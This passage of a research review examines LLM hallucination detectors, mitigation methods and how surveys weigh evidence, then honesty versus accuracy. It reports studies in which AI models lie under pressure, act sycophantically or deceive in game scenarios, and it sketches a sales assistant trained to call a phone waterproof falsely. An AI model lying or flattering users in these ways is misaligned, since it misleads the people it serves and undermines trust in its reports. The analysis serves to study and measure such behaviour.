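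*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 methods on four tasks. A method's ranking on one task barely predicted its ranking on another, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. Most methods worked moderately well on short factual questions and poorly on answers about a supplied document. For Llama 2 13B's answers about documents, the best detector was the number of tokens, which scored 0.75. The hallucination rate rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth of answers to 85 per cent in the longest, but token count was almost useless for detecting hallucinations among answers of similar length.

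The poor results on documents make sense because uncertainty is a sign that a model lacks knowledge, which is often a different problem from unfaithfulness to a source. A model that adds a true detail from memory may be quite certain of it, yet RAGTruth counts the detail as a hallucination because the document doesn't contain it.

Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested no commercial ones.

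### Whether the surveys warned readers

In 2024, Yuxia Wang and colleagues pointed out three problems with claim checking: mistakes in splitting an answer carry over into later steps, researchers don't agree on how small an atomic claim should be, and they had no standard for judging the intermediate steps. They called the evaluation of fact-checkers a "chicken and egg situation", because fact-checkers are themselves used to evaluate models. They don't discuss errors that cancel out, which Min and colleagues had described a year earlier.

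The warning about the other detectors came mainly from experiments. Lamba and colleagues wrote in August 2026, three months after *PARALLAX*, that most detection methods check outputs instead of diagnosing the internal mechanisms behind hallucination. But Alansari and Luqman cite many detectors that read internal states. One of these, HalluShift, scored 0.31 on HaluBench in *PARALLAX*, well below chance.

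A survey that repeats a detector's published score also repeats any flaw in the test behind it. Future surveys could record who or what labelled the answers, whether the input gave the correct answer away, and how well answer length alone did on the same test.

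## Surveys of mitigation methods and how they weigh evidence

Mitigation methods try to prevent false or unsupported output, or to correct it before the user sees it, whereas detectors only flag doubtful answers. The surveys describe dozens of mitigation methods, from a single instruction in the prompt to a new training procedure. Someone choosing between them needs to know how well each one works, on which errors, and what trade-offs it involves.

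### How the surveys arrange the methods

*A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) sorts 32 papers by technique. Its two main groups are "prompt engineering", which includes retrieval and methods in which a model revises its own answer, and "developing models", which includes new ways of picking tokens and extra training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang and colleagues) sorts remedies by the cause of the hallucination, which may lie in the training data, the training process or the way the software picks tokens. Lamba and colleagues use the same three stages but also separate mitigation from prevention. Alansari and Luqman sort by technique, with groups for prompts, retrieval, reasoning and training.

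| Method | Tonmoy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Prompt engineering | Data | Mitigation, data |
| Changes to decoding | Developing models | Inference | Mostly prevention, inference |
| Self-checking | Prompt engineering | Inference | Mitigation, inference |
| Training to abstain | Developing models | No section | No section |

Some of the surveys' category choices are hard to explain. Tonmoy and colleagues put the method TWEAK under fine-tuning, although they say it changes only the decoding and needs no retraining. Their retrieval category also includes a method that retrieves nothing and instead uses one model to find uncertain words and another to replace them. Lamba and colleagues define prevention as work done before or during a model's development, but count the wording of prompts as prevention. Huang and colleagues list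 one method, RARR, as a remedy for both faulty data and faulty decoding. RARR looks up evidence for a finished answer and revises the answer, which could plausibly help with both. But a remedy that fits two causes weakens their claim that sorting by cause leads to targeted treatment.

### One method of each kind

The original system for retrieval-augmented generation, by Lewis and colleagues, has two parts. A retriever scores Wikipedia passages for relevance to a question $x$ and keeps the best few. A generator then computes the probability of an answer $y$ given each passage $z$, and the system weights these probabilities by relevance:

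$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a user asks for the mother of Afonso II, and the retriever gives a weight of 0.7 to a page about him and 0.3 to a page about his son, Afonso III. If the generator gives Dulce a probability of 0.9 with the first page and 0.1 with the second, her overall probability is 0.66. With the weights reversed, it is 0.34, and the system would probably answer Urraca, the mother of Afonso III.

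Many later systems paste retrieved passages into the prompt. They may search once before answering, repeatedly while writing, or afterwards to check a draft. Huang and colleagues say that retrieval fills gaps in knowledge "without affecting the performance of LLM", but soon add that irrelevant documents can lower performance. Their example supports the second statement. A user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, the search returns a passage about high altitudes, and the model answers 95°C. The model probably would have answered correctly without the search, so one remedy is to search only when the subject is obscure.

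Decoding methods change how the software picks each token. In DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", the software reads off next-token probabilities from an earlier layer $M$ of the model as well as from the last layer $N$. It then favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log P_N(v) - \log P_M(v)$$

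If Urraca's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and Dulce's from 0.10 to 0.40, their scores are 0.22 and 1.39, so DoLa picks Dulce although Urraca is still more probable. By this rule alone, an absurd word whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score higher than both, at 4.6. DoLa therefore considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, a filter called the *adaptive plausibility constraint*. Among those tokens, DoLa favors the one whose probability grows by the largest factor between layers, which is almost the reverse of Lamba and colleagues' description of it as choosing the response that is most consistent across layers.

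Chain-of-Verification is a form of self-checking. The model drafts an answer, plans questions that would test it, answers those questions separately so that the draft doesn't influence them, and writes a revised answer. If a draft names Urraca as Afonso's mother, a test question might be whom his father, Sancho I, married. If the model answers Dulce, it can correct the draft. The method uses no outside information, so it can't correct a fact that the model gets wrong however the question is put. It also multiplies the computation needed for an answer. Huang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to correct itself may be unreliable.

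R-Tuning trains a model to abstain. Its developers run the model once over a set of training questions and compare its predictions with the correct answers, so a lucky guess is treated the same as a reliable answer. They then add refusal wording to the examples the model got wrong and train it on the whole set. Yuxia Wang and colleagues say that methods of this type effectively control answers to unknown questions, but take extra work to prepare and might cause the model to lose some of its existing knowledge.

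*Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language AI systems, describes a more elaborate procedure that combines abstention with self-checking. Each training example contains a first answer, a question that checks it by rephrasing or logical variation, a reply to that question, a second answer, and a judgement on whether they all agree. If they don't, the example ends in abstention. Such an example may contain a false first answer, and ordinary training would teach the model to write it. The developers therefore leave those tokens out of the training loss:

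$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a stage that contains a hallucinated answer and 1 otherwise. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tests what appears to be the same method, under the name VeriFY. A version without the masking more often abstained when it didn't need to, especially in smaller models.

### Correct answers lost to abstention

A method that makes a model abstain will usually suppress some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. After training, it answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its developers could truthfully report that wrong answers fell by three quarters without mentioning that correct answers fell by a sixth.

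| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| After training | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Original model with 40 answers withheld at random | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| A much more cautious model | 15 | 10 | 75 |

The trained model does far better than random withholding, so it has learned something about which questions it is likely to get wrong. The much more cautious model achieves the same percentage reduction in hallucinations, cutting wrong answers by three quarters, but few people would want to use it.

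Which model is best depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, the original model scores $60 - 40\lambda$ and the trained one $50 - 10\lambda$. The trained model is better if

$$50 - 10\lambda > 60 - 40\lambda, \quad\text{that is, if } \lambda > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A doctor looking up a dose would surely accept fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but a quiz team with no penalty for guessing wouldn't. The much more cautious model beats the original only if $\lambda$, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 1.5. A test that counts only correct answers sets $\lambda$ to zero and so favours the original model.

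Some recent experiments measure both how much a method reduces hallucination and how often it makes models refuse questions they could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares a written instruction to abstain with a separate gate that can withhold the answer, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Without either, the models hallucinated on 30 to 50 per cent of items. The instruction reduced this to 6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo and to zero for the other two, but those two then refused 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. The gate caused no needless refusals, but the models still hallucinated on 18 to 24 per cent of items. Using both reduced the rate to between 0 and 4 per cent.

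The models are old, and the paper tests its own method. Its most useful result may be how well the plain instruction did, since adding an instruction takes almost no resources. Anyone proposing a more demanding method should show that it beats one. But the instruction was less dependable on the weakest model. When the test supplied TruthfulQA questions without context and expected a refusal for each, GPT-3.5-turbo refused only 62 per cent with the instruction, while the gate produced refusals for at least 98 per cent on all three models. This test measures whether a model follows the rule about context, since the model may well know the answer to a TruthfulQA question.

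*Do I Really Know?* compares VeriFY with two other ways of deciding when to abstain. One is knowledge probing, which trains the model to decline questions it seems not to know, and the other checks whether repeated answers agree. VeriFY retained substantially more correct answers than knowledge probing, with a similar or lower hallucination rate. Although it was trained only on TriviaQA, it also reduced hallucination on other question sets. This comparison was also run by the method's developers, but they did at least count the correct answers that each method lost.

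### What the surveys record about the evidence

Yuxia Wang's team complained in 2024 that the survey by Tonmoy and colleagues "lacks comparison between different approaches and discussions to identify open questions and challenges". The table below divides this complaint into seven questions and answers them for three surveys. The survey by Huang and colleagues covers much more than mitigation, so the answers for it refer only to the introduction and the mitigation chapter.

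| Question | Tonmoy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did they select papers? | Not stated | Not stated | Stated, with numbers |
| How large are the effects? | One figure in the text | No figures | One study per technique |
| Do methods share a baseline? | No | No | No |
| What do methods cost? | In words, for some | In words | High, moderate or low |
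| Did any later test fail? | Not recorded | One case, on model editing | Not recorded |
| How many correct answers are lost? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Which methods have the strongest evidence? | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

Tonmoy and colleagues summarise the 32 papers in a table with columns for tasks, metrics, models, datasets and limitations, but none for results. Eleven rows list the limitations as "Details not provided", including the row for R-Tuning, which has an obvious risk of making a model refuse to answer too often. Eleven papers, not all the same ones, relied at least partly on ROUGE or on BLEU, another measure of word overlap.

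The table also contains errors. The row for *Mind's Mirror*, a method for training small models, lists the same tasks, metrics, models and datasets as the row for EVER, an unrelated method. According to the limitations column, *Mind's Mirror* used one teacher model, GPT-3.5, and one student, T5-Base, but T5-Base isn't among the models listed. The row for DoLa lists GPT-4 as a model that its developers tested. DoLa needs access to a model's layers, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4, so the developers presumably used GPT-4 to judge outputs.

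Huang and colleagues are more helpful for choosing a method, because they end each part with the advantages and drawbacks of the methods it covers. They note, for example, that data filtering becomes difficult as datasets grow, and that model editing can damage knowledge it wasn't meant to change. They also cite a later study that found editing methods generalise poorly and vary between model architectures. But they call many methods effective without saying how effective, so a reader can't tell a large improvement from a small one.

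Lamba and colleagues promise "quantitative comparisons of effectiveness and computational cost", and their two tables give one study for each of 21 techniques. Retrieval gains 10 points on a set of factual questions, feedback from an AI model wins 71 per cent of preference comparisons, and confidence calibration lowers an error measure from 2.54 to 1.14. The techniques can't be ranked from these figures, which measure different things. The figure for fact-checking, 93.42, measures how well a method *finds* false statements, not how many it removes. The evidence for adversarial training comes from MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of small images. Lamba and colleagues mention that robustness may not fully transfer to language, but still list the result as evidence on preventing hallucination.

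They also say they recorded the strength of the evidence for each study, but neither table has a column for it, though that would have been the most useful column.

Medical reviewers follow stricter procedures. In a systematic review of a drug, they normally state their search method in advance, check each trial for bias, combine comparable results into one estimate and rate its certainty. Lamba and colleagues borrow the flow diagram from PRISMA, a standard for reporting such reviews. The diagram makes their selection of 30 articles easier to follow, but it can't make the articles' results comparable.

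Survey writers can reasonably argue that pooling results across studies would, for now, probably mislead more than it helped. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, but developers replace language models every few months, so an average of DoLa's effect on the first LLaMA models and on models from 2026 would describe no system that anyone uses. Researchers also test on different questions. In the first 50 references that Yuxia Wang and colleagues counted, the most common test, HotpotQA, appeared only 11 times.

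This reply doesn't excuse the other gaps, because even without pooling results, a survey can say how it found its papers, report how many correct answers a method loses, and look for failed re-tests. It could also add a table column naming the newest model on which each method has been independently tested. The column would go out of date, but it would show readers how old the evidence was.

### Tests on the same models

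Contrastive decoding shows why later tests matter. Besides DoLa, it includes several methods for models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Visual Contrastive Decoding alters the input in a way likely to provoke such errors, then suppresses the tokens that become more probable. Its developers reported large gains on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present.

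*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined this method and two similar ones and called the POPE results "highly misleading". *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the central adjustment in these methods carries no information about whether a question involves a hallucination. This was true at every layer of the network, including layers that already contained information about which objects were present.

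In free descriptions, the improvement came from the plausibility constraint. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "frisbee" 0.1 for the next word. Ordinary sampling picks a wrong word 30 per cent of the time. If the constraint removes every token with less than half the top probability, only "dog" remains, so the error disappears even if the contrast has no effect. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, also picks "dog" and doesn't need an altered image. The paper therefore recommends comparing such methods with greedy decoding, and with meaningless adjustments as a control, before accepting their gains.

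The finding is also relevant to a disagreement between the surveys. Huang and colleagues describe randomness in sampling as a source of false content, while Lamba and colleagues list greedy decoding and low randomness among the causes of hallucination. Both can be true, since a model that always picks the most likely token will repeat a mistake whenever the wrong token is the most likely one. For image descriptions, though, less randomness seems to explain the benefit.

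*CONCOR* (2026) offers a fairer way to compare these methods. It runs four of them and ordinary decoding on the same models, the smaller and larger versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It measures how strongly and consistently each method shifts the probabilities in the right direction, and separately whether the final answers improve. If a method improves answers without a consistent shift in the right direction, something else probably caused the improvement.

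Surveys have been slow to reflect doubts about contrastive decoding. In August 2026, more than a year after *The Mirage of Performance Gains* challenged the method, *Beyond Tokens* still stated that recent studies had demonstrated its effectiveness against object hallucination.

These results don't settle whether DoLa works on text. *Steering off Course: Reliability Challenges in Steering Language Models* (2025) repeated DoLa's tests on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA and FACTOR, a test of factuality in news text. It used the settings that gave DoLa its highest score on each model, which favours DoLa because ordinary users have no answer key for choosing settings. The greedy-decoding explanation doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, which involve no sampling, but TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores have their own faults.

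The evidence for retrieval is stronger. In HalluHard, web search considerably lowered models' hallucination rates, but they remained high, and the benchmark favours search because models are asked for sources. The evidence supports the surveys' claim that retrieval reduces hallucination, but doesn't show that it solves the problem. Abstention also reduces wrong answers in tests on the same models, though it removes some correct ones too.

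### Designed for a category or filed under it

Publication dates mostly rule out the possibility that developers chose a category from the surveys and built a remedy for it. Lewis and colleagues published their retrieval system in 2020, before any of the nine surveys. ChatProtect removes contradictions between a model's own sentences, which fit what Zhang and colleagues call a context conflict, but it appeared a few months before their survey. Of the 32 methods in Tonmoy and colleagues' survey, only EVER is described in Ji's terms, as correcting both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

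Other methods were first developed for purposes unrelated to hallucination. Self-consistency decoding samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Lamba and colleagues list it as a way to prevent hallucination, but their evidence is a gain of 17.9 points on school mathematics problems. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a table matching ten mitigation methods with the types of hallucination they can address in AI agents. Each match is a prediction until someone tests the method on that type of hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that methods correct some types far more often than others, which suggests that many of these predictions would fail.

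Context-aware decoding is closer to a method built for one category. Its developers wanted models to follow a supplied document even when it contradicts their stored knowledge, which Huang and colleagues would call avoiding context inconsistency. The software computes each token's probability with the document $c$ and without it, and amplifies the difference:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log P(v \mid c, x) + \alpha\left[\log P(v \mid c, x) - \log P(v \mid x)\right]$$

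A larger $\alpha$ gives the document more influence. The developers tested the method partly on questions whose documents contradict what the model has learned, and the rate of exact matches with the expected answer rose to as much as 2.9 times the original. But if the document is wrong, the method reduces faithfulness hallucinations while increasing factuality hallucinations.

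## Honesty and factual accuracy

Honesty, as most researchers use the word, concerns whether a model's statements match its beliefs, while factual accuracy concerns whether they match the world. A model that follows a wrong document may state something false even though it would have answered correctly without the document. A person who did this would be making a mistake if the document had changed their mind, but doing something closer to lying if they didn't believe what they said.

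### Statements, beliefs and facts

The most exact definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define three properties of an AI system, where $S$ is any statement:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:}\quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))\\
\text{Undeluded:}\quad & \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))\\
\text{Honest:}\quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))
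\end{aligned}
$$

A system that states only what it believes (honest) and has only true beliefs (undeluded) must also be truthful. Every false statement therefore involves either a false belief or a mismatch between statement and belief. A system that never says anything is trivially truthful and honest, so these properties are only worth having in a system that also answers questions.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, use "honest" more broadly in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their honest assistant gives accurate information, is well calibrated (it is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence) and doesn't overstate what it knows or can do. Ideally, it is also honest about its own internal state. Evans and colleagues call the first of these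 requirements truthfulness, and they list good calibration under "broad truthfulness", not under honesty.

The question about Afonso II's mother, who was Dulce, shows how the properties come apart.

| Case | The model believes | It states | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Urraca | Urraca | No | Yes |
| Lie | Dulce | Urraca | No | No |
| True statement believed false | Urraca | Dulce | Yes | No |
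| Statement made without regard to truth | Neither | Either | Only if it states Dulce | No |

The third case could arise if someone told the model to mislead a user and the model's belief happened to be wrong. This couldn't last long, because the model would have to be wrong about everything it was meant to conceal. This is presumably why Evans and colleagues call a fully truthful system "almost guaranteed" to be honest.

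They also define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true. Suppose a shop trains an AI sales assistant on which replies lead to purchases, and it learns to tell customers that a phone is waterproof when it isn't. The assistant is lying by this definition, even if nobody can establish what it believes.

The fourth case comes from Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their output, so a model that produces a false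 claim is neither lying nor hallucinating. They distinguish two kinds of bullshitter and argue that models clearly meet at least one definition. Frankfurt's bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing, but their *Correction* (2024) repeats that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions. The claim that models are indifferent to truth is therefore easier to defend than a claim that they deceive.

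If indifference to truth makes output bullshit, the label applies to "Dulce" as much as to "Urraca". The label may justify distrusting a model in general, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

### What the hallucination surveys compare

The standards in the main hallucination surveys compare a model's output with a source, the user's input, the rest of the output or the facts. A checker can apply any of them without knowing what the model believes. A check against the facts therefore gives the same label to the sincere error and the lie in the table, and it doesn't flag the true statement that the model believes is false.

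These definitions leave honesty out rather than merging it with accuracy, since calling an answer a hallucination doesn't imply that the model was dishonest. But they don't separate a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact and states something else. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues recognise that both happen, attributing factual contradictions to the way a model captures, stores or *expresses* knowledge, but they put all of these in one category.

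Yuxia Wang and colleagues name sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, as a cause of factual error. Whether it is also dishonest depends on whether the model still believes the user is wrong when it agrees.

### Whether a confident error is dishonest

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Siheng Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) brings honesty and factual accuracy together. It defines an honest model as one that recognises what it knows and doesn't know (*self-knowledge*) and faithfully expresses what it knows (*self-expression*). The abstract gives two examples of dishonest behaviour: confidently presenting wrong answers and failing to express answers the model knows.

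The first example seems to confuse error with dishonesty. Someone who tells a tourist that a museum opens at nine, and believes it, is not being dishonest even if the museum opens at ten. Evans and colleagues would agree. Calling such errors dishonest also makes a model look more honest whenever it learns more facts, even if it treats the facts it already had the same as before.

One can reply that answering in a confident tone amounts to claiming certainty. A model that names Urraca in only six of ten attempts is uncertain, and answering "Urraca" without qualification hides this. A witness who is 60 per cent sure but swears he is certain misleads the court, even if he names the person he thinks most likely. Ignoring one's own uncertainty in this way is a failure of honesty, and Askell and colleagues include it in their list.

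This reply is convincing for the model whose answers vary, but not for one that answers "Urraca" all ten times. As far as repeated questioning can show, the second model has no uncertainty to conceal, so its error is an honest mistake. The phrase "confidently presenting wrong answers" covers both models.

Evans and colleagues' term *negligent falsehood* better suits the wavering model's answer. It means a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made by a system that could feasibly have recognised this. Negligence falls between an innocent mistake and a lie. Judging negligence requires knowing what information the system had and what current AI can work out from that information, but not why the system made the statement.

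Calibration scores don't settle whether a model is honest about its confidence. A model is well calibrated if

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{conf} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat y$ is its answer, $y$ the correct one and conf its confidence. This compares confidence with results, not with anything inside the model. A model that claimed 80 per cent confidence every time, and was right on 80 per cent of questions, would be perfectly calibrated even if it was really much surer of some answers than others.

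Siheng Li and colleagues cite two findings about how models state their confidence. In one, models trained on human feedback stated confidence levels that could be better calibrated than estimates from repeated sampling. In the other, models seemed to imitate the way people express confidence instead of assessing the answer. Both findings can be true, because imitated confidence levels may still be about right on average.

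The survey's measure of self-expression has a related problem. Researchers first identify questions whose answers a model knows, then calculate the share it answers correctly. If the first step works, a wrong answer shows that the model failed to express something it knew. But several of the benchmarks use the same "known" questions for every model, often on the grounds that Wikipedia was in the training data, although Siheng Li and colleagues acknowledge that models don't retain everything they train on.

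A model that has retained the answers to 70 of 100 such questions scores 70 per cent if it answers those correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. If it guesses at the other 30 and gets five right, it scores 75 per cent but gives 25 confident wrong answers. Guessing, which the survey calls dishonest, therefore raises the model's score on the measure of honest expression.

Siheng Li and colleagues discuss the underlying dispute near the end of their survey. They call the view of Askell and colleagues objective because it compares a model's statements with the world, and that of Evans and colleagues subjective because it compares them with the model's beliefs. This simplifies the first view, which also asks a model to be honest about its internal state. Li and colleagues see advantages in both views. People generally want accurate information, but supervisors will find accuracy hard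 to check if models come to know more than they do. A model that perfectly expresses its beliefs will still mislead people if those beliefs are wrong. Li and colleagues leave the dispute open, although they have already taken a side on confident errors in their definition of honesty.

### Lies under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure beliefs and statements separately. Their 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public, each concern a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has four steps:

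1. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in a press release.
2. The software asks the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, it adds two indirect questions to see whether the answers are consistent.
3. A judge model reduces each response to a definite value, such as "above 5 per cent", or records that the response has none.
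4. The software compares the statement under pressure, $S$, with the belief, $B$, and the belief with the truth, $T$.

The model is lying if its statement $S$ differs from its belief $B$, and inaccurate if $B$ differs from the truth $T$. A true statement therefore counts as a lie if the model believed it was false. If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers show no consistent belief, the test records this separately rather than as a lie.

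*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure. Some prompts give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact or repeat an earlier falsehood. Others ask for made-up statistics, disinformation, or more text for a misleading draft. In the sixth kind, private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. These examples need no questions about what the model believes, because the instructions contain the facts.

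Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. The table shows how often six of them lied.

| Model | Lied, % of examples |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 |
| o3-mini | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 |

None of the six models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. So even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied least, must have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in more than a quarter of cases.

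Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These opposite trends are good evidence that accuracy and honesty are separate qualities.

The fall in honesty may partly result from how the score is calculated. The score is one minus the share of lies, so examples in which a model has no consistent belief raise it. If a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 facts, a large one has them on 90, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure, the small model tells 25 lies and scores 75 per cent, while the large one tells 45 and scores 55. Ren and colleagues found that larger models held consistent beliefs more often. Another of their analyses avoids the problem by leaving out examples without consistent beliefs.

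They checked their method in two ways. First, people labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. Second, the team followed up GPT-4o's responses with a question that was meant to remove the pressure and in effect asked whether the model had told the truth. Its replies matched the test's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases the test had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. This second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can judge whether a statement was false without having intended to deceive when it made it.

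Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement one believes false in order to get someone to accept it. They build this intention into the test situations and don't check for it in each response. In some examples, the user isn't the one being deceived. Someone who asks for disinformation knows that it is false, so a model that writes it is helping the user deceive other people. That is harmful, but it differs from lying to the user, and a company choosing a customer-service model would want separate figures for the two. The overall finding probably doesn't depend on such cases, since no single kind of pressure accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

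Ren and colleagues also criticize developers for presenting tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. They mention TruthfulQA, on which larger models now score higher, and a 2023 document in which Anthropic said its honesty evaluations test whether models provide "accurate and factual information". This wording is consistent with the 2021 definition by Askell and colleagues, which starts with accurate information. But such tests don't show whether a model lies, which is what a reader would expect from the everyday sense of "honest".

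### Inability that looks like honesty

*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests three things under the heading of honesty: self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. It uses ten scenarios and nine models that are now old. Some of the consistency tests measure whether answers change when the spacing or punctuation of a prompt changes, which has little to do with honesty in the ordinary sense. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers may come from the limits of the technology, and that their work doesn't separate inability from dishonesty.

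The same problem affects their scores for deception. In one scenario, the model plays a werewolf in a party game and has to hide this from the other players. In another, it is asked to mislead a burglar about which object is valuable, or to help a burglar mislead the police. Two more scenarios test for sycophancy by giving the user a persona or a stated preference. The table compares two of the models, and lower figures mean less deception. The last column leaves out the game and is recalculated from the published scores.

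| Model | Sycophancy, persona | Sycophancy, preference | Burglar tasks | Werewolf game | Average | Average without the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 24.1 | 62.5 | 96.9 | 55.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.7 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 6.8 | 42.3 | 54.2 |

Llama 2 13B has the highest average of the nine models, which makes it look more honest than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o ranks above it when the game is excluded. Chern and colleagues read Llama 2 13B's responses and found that it tended to give itself away with phrases such as "as one of werewolves", so its poor play raised its honesty score. GPT-4o's score on the burglar tasks also needs interpretation, because it misled the burglar every time and never helped him mislead the police, which many people would consider right in both cases.

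Knowledge affects the self-knowledge score in a similar way. Part of the score is the share of questions on which the model either correctly answers something it knows or declines to answer something it doesn't. The models rarely declined, so, as Chern and colleagues point out, those that knew more scored higher. A model that never declined could score 50 per cent if it knew half the answers, but 33 per cent if it knew a third.

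Sycophancy is especially hard to classify. Chern and colleagues count it as deception, Siheng Li and colleagues as a failure of self-expression, and Yuxia Wang and colleagues as a cause of factual error. Each may be right about some cases. Suppose a user adds "I think it was Urraca" and the model switches its answer from Dulce to Urraca. The model may have taken the remark as evidence, as a person might if they assumed the user had studied the subject. The new answer is then a sincere error. But if the model still answers Dulce when someone asks neutrally, it told the user something it didn't believe.

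The usual measure is the share of answers that change after the user gives an opinion, so it can't separate these cases. Siheng Li and colleagues' definition even includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Ren and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these could change a model's belief. A neutral follow-up question, like the one they put to GPT-4o, would also help distinguish a changed belief from a concealed one.

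### Finding out what a model believes

All of this assumes that models have beliefs and that researchers can find out what they are. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought it was unclear whether systems such as GPT-3 had beliefs. They expected good methods to attribute beliefs that predict a system's competent behaviour and correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour.

Ren and colleagues define a model's beliefs by its behaviour, as the answers it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For example, a model that says the capital of France is Paris should also send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. This definition is workable and doesn't require models to believe things the way people do.

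The test fails if something has also made the neutral answers false. Suppose the phone shop trains its assistant to call the phone waterproof in every conversation. The assistant will give the same answer with and without pressure, so the test will record a sincere but inaccurate belief. That may be correct, since training could have changed how the model represents the phone, but the model may still represent the phone as not waterproof and have learned not to say so. Behaviour alone can't always show which has happened.

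Some researchers therefore look inside the model. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations. Siheng Li and colleagues report that one such probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time on average. Another group used no labels, and instead required the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one:

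$$p(S) + p(\text{not } S) = 1$$

One method assumes that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so if "Dulce was his mother" gets 0.9, "Dulce was not his mother" should get 0.1. Later researchers found that this method was sensitive to the wording of the prompt and not very accurate. Supervised probes handled unfamiliar kinds of statements better when they were trained on 40 datasets.

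Probing experiments by Ye and colleagues (2026) and by Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also suggest that models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. Neither result shows that the models were lying, since they may have been unable to use that information when answering.

A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting something other than belief in their truth. For most statements, the truth is also what people usually write, so a probe trained on ordinary facts could learn to detect either. Popular myths would be a better test. If a probe marks "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as true, it may be tracking what people often write. Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly wouldn't refute Hicks and colleagues, because a system can represent the truth and still be indifferent to it when it produces an answer.

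Changing the internal activations gives more direct evidence than reading them. Ren and colleagues tried a method called LoRRA on two Llama 2 models. They ran each training input $x$ with an instruction to be honest ($x^+$) and with one to be dishonest ($x^-$), and took the difference between the resulting activations at a given layer:

$$v = \text{Act}(x^+) - \text{Act}(x^-), \qquad r = \text{Act}(x) + \alpha v$$

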